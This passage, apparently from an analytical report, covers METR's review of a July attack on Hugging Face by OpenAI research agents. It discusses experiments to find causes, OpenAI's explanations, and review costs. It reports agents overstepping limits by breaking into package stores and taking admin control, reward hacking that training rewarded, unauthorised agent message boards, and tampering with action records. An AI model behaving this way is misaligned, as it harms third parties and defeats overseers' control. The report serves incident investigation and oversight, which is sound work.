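The top-left group repeats the July conditions and has an attack rate of 60 percent. Removing the board cuts the rate to 8 percent, making the task solvable cuts it to 20, and adding the prohibition cuts it to 30. Under the July instructions, an impossible task adds 40 percentage points to the rate when there is a board but only 6 when there is none. An investigator with these results should attribute the attacks to the combination, because neither an impossible task nor a board would cause many attacks alone.

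With 25 runs in each group, or 200 in all, every condition would have 100 runs on each side of the comparison. That would detect a difference between rates of 40 and 60 percent about four times in five. Detecting an equally large interaction between two conditions takes about four times as many runs (own arithmetic).

Investigators have to freeze the copy of the board, so that agents can read it but can't see each other's posts. Otherwise one agent's discovery could change the behaviour of all the rest, and a hundred agents sharing a board would be closer to one independent result than to a hundred. A frozen board can't show how such a board arises. To study that, investigators would need to launch many separate groups of agents and count the groups in which a board appears.

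The same setting could test METR's view of the motive. Investigators could put the scorer's code and worked solutions in separate, clearly labelled folders on the imitation site, then record which folder each agent opens first. If METR is right, most agents would open the code first. The main difficulty with these experiments is that an agent may realise it is being tested and behave differently, especially if it has read about the July attack.

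METR could not run such an experiment on the internal research model because it had been deactivated. METR could have used Sol if the scope had allowed, but Sol agents on the board joined the attack at about half the rate of the others, so results from Sol might not apply to the main attacker. A developer that deactivates a dangerous model should make sure investigators can still run it in a sealed environment.

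OpenAI's later test is the closest thing to a rerun. In it, the tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. The report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT software in one passage and to the software for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It calls the experiments preliminary.

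### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also traces some of the behaviour to training, where models had learned reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

| Suggested cause | What OpenAI's report documents | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The never-solved 22 percent of tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the board | Difficulty drove agents to probe their environment and find the board |
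| Persistence | Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board | Persistence amplified the misbehaviour |
| Reward hacking | Cheating became more common in training, and some of it earned rewards | Those rewards reinforced the behaviour seen in July |
| An earlier message board | The model trained while agents were using one, and serious unauthorised communication increased | This training made the idea of a board more obvious in July |

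A task that OpenAI's models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one they had solved (own arithmetic). This may be partly because an agent with a solvable task can finish before it finds the board. The figures on persistence have the same problem, since an agent that runs longer has more chances to find the board even if it is no more determined than the others.

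OpenAI gives examples of rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the code and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. These cases show that training sometimes rewarded break-ins, but not how much this contributed to the attack in July.

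The training trends come largely from OpenAI's automated reviews of chains of thought. A similar rise would appear if a model became more open about its cheating, though this seems unlikely to explain all of it. The overall rate of communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began when models generalised from training with an official tool for working together. The explanation is reasonable, but the report does not describe a comparison with a model without that training.

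OpenAI could test these explanations by training a model without the suspect episodes, which would be expensive. It could also give the same sealed test to saved versions of the internal research model from before and after it encountered the May message board. If only the later version looked for a board, that would be good evidence that exposure to the May board mattered, although other training in between could also have changed the model.

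The least convincing part of OpenAI's account is its claim that the attack was an outlier. The July attack was exceptional in scale, but The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so the behaviour behind the attack had been developing for two months.

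### A security failure or misaligned behaviour?

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, argues that the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary engineering. OpenAI gave its agents permissive instructions and software, did not adequately monitor the network traffic from their environment, and let them interfere with the record of their own actions. Haldar would examine all of this before considering the models' goals as an explanation. Others call the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the agents pursued aims their developer did not want. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security.

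Haldar is right that better engineering could have stopped the attack. The agents needed a route to the internet, and OpenAI's package store gave them one. Closing it would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' motives. The hundredfold drop in OpenAI's later test also supports this. Tamper-proof logs are a weaker part of the argument, because they would have helped investigators afterwards but would not have contained the agents. Monitoring would not have been enough either, since an alert on 27 June reached OpenAI's staff and they let the test continue.

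Poor security explains why the agents succeeded, but not why they tried. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open some linked files, so it tried to break into the package store to get them. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so a permissive hacking test can't fully explain the agents' behaviour. In July, many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. One said it continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

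The best way to decide between the two views is to count attempted break-ins in an environment that agents can't escape. If attempts nearly disappear when agents have clear instructions and normal product software, Haldar's view would look much stronger. If agents keep trying despite an explicit prohibition, especially on ordinary office tasks, the problem lies mainly in the model, and better security would only contain it. The evidence so far suggests that misaligned behaviour explains the attempts and weak security explains the damage. Agents found several ways out in July, so a developer that fixed only its security would be relying on them never finding another.

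## What the review cost and how to budget another

METR estimates that its review cost about $400,000 in API credits. The estimate excludes other costs, and METR does not state whether it valued the credits at OpenAI's list price.

| Input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Three |
| Time on site | Six days in three visits, from 29 July to 16 August |
| Writing and redaction | Until publication on 26 August |
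| Transcripts | About 1,300 |
| API credits | About $400,000 |
| Credits per transcript | About $308 (own arithmetic) |
| Credits per investigator-day on site | About $22,000 (own arithmetic) |

The $308 paid for much more than reading one transcript once. METR ran twelve sweeps, reassembled files, estimated times, and redid much of its earlier analysis when the fuller data arrived. Another team should therefore base its budget on how long its transcripts are and how many times a model will read them, rather than multiplying its number of transcripts by $308.

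### Costs outside the $400,000

Salaries are probably the largest omitted cost. The investigators worked on the report on site and between visits, and sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August. METR has not published their hours. If all three had worked every weekday from 29 July to 26 August, they would have worked a combined 63 days, which would cost about $95,000 at an assumed $1,500 per person per day for pay and overheads (own arithmetic).

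OpenAI's staff also spent time collecting data, checking some of METR's results and answering questions. Someone had to check successive drafts of the 91-page report for confidential material, which probably involved lawyers.

The cost of extracting the data may be the hardest of these to predict. A developer that already stores complete transcripts with exact times could supply them much more cheaply than one that has to piece them together.

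### A formula for the cost of reading

The amount of text that a model has to read is

*tokens* = *transcripts* × *mean length* × *passes*,

where a pass is one reading of every transcript. The cost of the review is then

*cost* = *tokens* × *price per token* + *staff* + *data preparation*.

OpenAI removed some details about the transcripts' length from METR's report. If we assume a mean of 5 million tokens per transcript, one pass over 1,300 transcripts uses 6.5 billion tokens, and twelve passes use 78 billion.

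Providers charge separately for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes, including its reasoning (output). GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens until 21 August, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the prices of Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the same family, but not Sol's (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*). The investigators therefore did all their on-site work before Sol's price fell.

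At $5 per million, 78 billion input tokens cost $390,000. This is very close to METR's figure, but the match is partly luck, because the 5 million tokens are an assumption and the calculation leaves out the model's output and everything METR did besides the twelve sweeps. Output would add $23,400 if the model wrote one token for every hundred it read, or $117,000 if it wrote five (own arithmetic).

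Caching could have made the bill much smaller. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse some of its earlier processing, and OpenAI then charges a tenth of the normal input price for the reused text. This suits a sweep, where investigators ask several questions about the same text. They have to put the transcript first in each request and the question last, and ask all their questions about one stretch of text before moving to the next, because a provider stores the processing for only a limited time.

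At list price, $400,000 would have bought 80 billion tokens of new input or 800 billion of cached input (own arithmetic). The total is therefore compatible with METR having paid list price, but doesn't prove it. Calculating the mean transcript length from the total would also require knowing how much of the input was cached.

The table below shows what 78 billion input tokens would cost with different models. The last column assumes that the first pass stores the text and the other eleven reuse it. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late August, sets the price of storing text at 25% above the normal input price, and the table applies the same surcharge to July prices. The GPT-6 prices come from a later OpenAI list.

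| Model | Price per million input tokens | Nothing cached | Eleven of twelve passes cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during the review | $5.00 | $390,000 | $76,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $312,000 | $61,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | $2.00 | $156,000 | $31,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $15,600 | $3,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $780,000 | $153,000 |
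| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $156,000 | $31,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $7,800 | $1,500 |

(Own arithmetic, rounded and without output.)

Prices change so quickly that a budget based on METR's bill would soon be out of date. GPT-6 Sol costs 60 percent less per input token than GPT-5.6 Sol did during the review. Some price cuts may also be temporary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August price as promotional and guarantees it only until 21 November.

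Long requests are a less obvious expense, because OpenAI charges double the input price for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a context window of about a million tokens, so the model could read a fifth of a 5-million-token transcript at once. At August's prices, twelve passes would cost $624,000 with long requests and $312,000 with short ones (own arithmetic). Splitting the text into shorter pieces avoids the surcharge but makes the model more likely to miss a connection between two distant events.

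### What the rate limits allowed

A rate limit caps the tokens a user can send to a model each minute. METR's limit was initially 40 million. At METR's request, OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. The times below are for all 1,300 transcripts, with the same assumed length.

| Tokens per minute | One pass | Twelve passes | Highest spending per minute, at $5 per million |
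|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 2 h 43 min | 32.5 hours | $200 |
| 180 million | 36 min | 7.2 hours | $900 |
| 400 million | 16 min | 3.25 hours | $2,000 |

(Own arithmetic.)

These are minimum times because they exclude failed requests and the analysis agents' later work. The increase still mattered a great deal because the team was on site for two days at a time. With a limit of 40 million, twelve sweeps would take up most of a visit, and correcting a badly worded question would take a lot of time. At 400 million, the investigators could read some results, reword the question and rerun the whole sweep within the hour.

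A high limit also makes it easy to waste money. At $2,000 a minute, $400,000 lasts three hours and twenty minutes. Investigators should try each question on a few dozen stretches of text first, and set a spending cap before running that question on all the text.

A higher rate limit could not help three people read the results faster. In the worked example, the three sweeps that METR left mostly unread cost $97,500, which would pay for 65 days of an investigator's time at $1,500 a day. That is more than three times the investigator time the team spent on site (own arithmetic).

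METR could not have spent its API credits on salaries. When a developer lets reviewers use its model to read as much as they want, but the reviewers have to find the money for people, they have a strong incentive to run another sweep instead of adding an investigator. A funder who wants a more reliable report should probably pay for people to check the results.

### How long people would need

A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 325,000 hours to read 6.5 billion tokens once, or roughly 185 working years of 220 eight-hour days. At $1,500 a day, that would cost about $61 million, whereas Sol could read them once for $32,500 plus the charge for its output (own arithmetic).

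If METR's three investigators had spent eight hours a day on site just reading, they would have covered about 2.9 million tokens, little more than half of one 5-million-token transcript.

The cost comparison overstates the model's advantage, because reading everything would give a person a much better understanding than a sweep does. The comparison also depends on the length of the transcripts. Twenty transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 100 hours to read, so three people could read them all in just over four days. For an incident of that size, investigators should read the transcripts themselves and use a model to help them find things and check their notes.

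### Budgets for a large and a small incident

The budget below compares the July review with a review of a 20-transcript incident. It assumes the same mean transcript length and number of passes for both, no caching, one output token per 100 input tokens, and $1,500 per day of staff time. It uses July's prices because current prices are promotional.

| Item | 1,300 transcripts | 20 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
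| Tokens read | 78 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Time at 40 million tokens a minute | 32.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Input | $390,000 | $6,000 |
| Output | $23,400 | $360 |
| Investigators | $90,000 (60 days) | $22,500 (15 days) |
| Data preparation and legal review | $60,000 (40 days) | $7,500 (5 days) |
| Total | $563,400 | $36,360 |
| Total per transcript | $433 | $1,818 |
| Model's share of the total | 73% | 17% |

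(Own arithmetic. The days of staff time are assumptions.)

The small review costs four times as much per transcript because somebody has to agree the scope, secure the records and write a report however few transcripts there are. Economising on the model makes little sense here. Using a second model from another developer for all twelve passes might add another $6,000 or so and would provide a useful check on the first.

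In the large review, mean transcript length affects the cost most. If the transcripts average 10 million tokens instead of 5 million, the cost of running the model doubles to about $827,000. An investigator should therefore ask the developer for the total token count before agreeing on a budget. The developer can compute it from the files without anyone reading them.

Investigators should also set aside money for repeating work. Greenblatt says METR's investigators reached a decent understanding of many central points only on the final day of their last visit. A team that had used all its credits by then would have had to publish its earlier analysis.

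### Ways to spend less

The cheapest way to reduce the cost is to search the transcripts first and have a model read only those that match. METR's 1,300 transcripts came from a test with tens of thousands of agents. If the full set had contained 20,000 transcripts of the same length, having a model read them all once would have cost $500,000 instead of $32,500 (own arithmetic). Searching for a fixed string costs almost nothing, but it misses agents that used different words or encoded what they wrote. Investigators should therefore also have a model read a random sample of the transcripts that did not match.

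Once investigators have chosen the transcripts, they can reduce the cost of the twelve sweeps in several ways:

| Method | Cost of input | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve full sweeps with Sol | $390,000 | – |
| Nine questions instead of twelve | $292,500 | Anything that only the other three would find |
| The same twelve, with caching | $76,000 | The chance to write later questions in light of earlier answers |
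| Luna first, then Sol on the tenth that Luna flags | $54,600 | Cases that Luna misses |
| A random tenth of the transcripts | $39,000 | Rare behaviour |
| All twelve questions in one request | $32,500 | Attention to each question |

(Own arithmetic, at July's price for Sol and the price of Luna from 30 July.)

Caching is the best place to start, because it doesn't change what the model reads. But investigators get the full saving only if their questions are ready together. METR could not have done that with its sweep for transcript tampering, which it added late. Investigators can run the obvious questions together and keep some of the budget for those that arise later.

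Screening with a cheaper model first saves almost as much as taking a random sample, and it still covers every transcript. But Sol never receives the text Luna rejects, so any real cases in it are missed. If Luna catches 80 percent of real cases and Sol recognises 90 percent of those, the two together catch only 72 percent. Investigators can measure the loss by running Sol on a random sample of the rejected text. The method became much more attractive on 30 July, the day after the review began, when Luna's input price fell from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens.

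Random samples work well for measuring common behaviour. If half of all agents do something, a random 130 of the 1,300 transcripts will usually give an estimate within about eight percentage points of the true share. But METR found only three to six agents that considered warning a person. A random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 53 to 73 percent chance of missing them all, assuming each was in a different transcript (own arithmetic). A team with little money could sample for common behaviours and pay for full sweeps only for the rare ones that would be most serious.

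Asking fewer questions saves time as well as money, since people have fewer results to check. But it can miss evidence, because a sweep on one subject sometimes turns up evidence on another, as METR's search for deleted messages did. Putting all the questions into one request keeps the range of subjects, but the model has more to look for at once and may overlook the less obvious cases. Investigators should compare both methods on a few transcripts before choosing the cheaper one.

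### Comparisons with other investigations

Commercial incident-response firms normally charge by the hour. At an assumed $400 an hour, $400,000 would buy 1,000 hours, or three people for about eight weeks. That price would include the investigators' pay, which METR's figure does not. Such a firm would be a reasonable choice to find out how an intruder got in, but studying agents' reasoning in 1,300 long transcripts would still require spending a lot on AI models.

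A public investigator has much larger fixed costs. Congress gave the US National Transportation Safety Board about $140 million for fiscal year 2024, so METR's credits would have paid for roughly one day of the board's work (own arithmetic). The board investigates many accidents at once and keeps specialists and laboratories ready for the next one. METR's review was cheap partly because the United States has no equivalent organisation for AI incidents, and three people had to interrupt other work to do it.

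METR may be limited more by the difficulty of finding people with the right skills than by money. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, to fund incident investigations and its other research. The credits for the July review would be under 0.6 percent of that sum (own arithmetic). METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation has to compete directly with AI developers for staff. It wants people who understand the newest safety research, and they could often work for the companies that METR assesses.

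METR's website lists 25 technical staff, now including Greenblatt, so a team of three would be about an eighth of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring from leading doctoral programmes and moving contractors into full-time jobs. But METR's later projects have also used very small teams. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. That is about 30 working days between them, compared with 18 on site for the July review (own arithmetic). If several developers had serious incidents in the same month, METR would probably have to turn some down.

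### Who should pay?

METR took no fee from OpenAI. According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks from AI systems. Donations pay for most of its work, and it refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, and it disclosed the $400,000 in its report.

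The credits are still a benefit from the company under investigation. How much this matters depends on what METR could use them for. Credits spent on reading OpenAI's transcripts are close to ordinary access to evidence, and it would be hard to argue that METR softened its findings to get more tokens for the same investigation. The credits probably also cost OpenAI less than their $400,000 list price, because list prices normally include a profit.

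METR's continuing use of free tokens is a bigger concern. Barnes wrote that several developers give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating their models. METR describes these tokens as significant and also uses them for engineering. The tokens save METR money, and a developer could withdraw them after an unwelcome report. METR does not appear to publish their total value. Publishing an annual figure for each company would let readers judge how much METR depends on it.

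METR could have afforded to pay for the credits, but that would not have made it independent. Its donors' money would have gone to the company under investigation, and it would still have needed OpenAI to raise the rate limits and switch off Sol's cyber filters. AWS also sells access to Sol, but a reviewer who used it would need permission to send the transcripts outside OpenAI. A better safeguard is a written agreement, made before the review starts, that sets the credits, rate limits and model access and forbids the company from reducing them because of what the reviewers find.

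Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for developers, charges fees, unlike METR. Under its *Our norms*, it asks for payment at fair market value and refuses any work where payment depends on the outcome. Fees make the developer pay for its own incident and let the reviewer hire more people as demand grows, but they also give the reviewer a reason to want the next contract. METR avoids that by refusing fees, but it still needs developers to invite it back, so the two models differ less than they seem to.

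Under both arrangements, the developer chooses its own investigator. A pooled fund could change this. Developers would pay in every year, and an independent board would choose the reviewers and pay for their time and tokens. Six reviews a year on the scale of the large budget above would cost about $3.4 million, or around $680,000 for each of five companies (own arithmetic). A large developer could afford that. Keeping the companies from controlling the board would be difficult, and a voluntary fund would have no power over a company that left it.

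Insurers already pay for many investigations of cyberattacks, and could do the same for incidents involving agents. An insurer wants to know the cause so it can decide whether to pay a claim and what to charge next year. This could work well for a business with 20 transcripts and a bill of $36,000. But the insurer would mostly ask about loss and liability, and would have no obvious reason to publish what it learned about the model.

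Public money is the best option for the most serious incidents, because a public body can choose an investigator without needing the developer's goodwill. METR already receives some public funding, through donations from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, but neither gave it any power over OpenAI. A government that funded such reviews would also have to require developers to hand over the transcripts and provide enough computing capacity to read them, or the company would still set the terms of the investigation.
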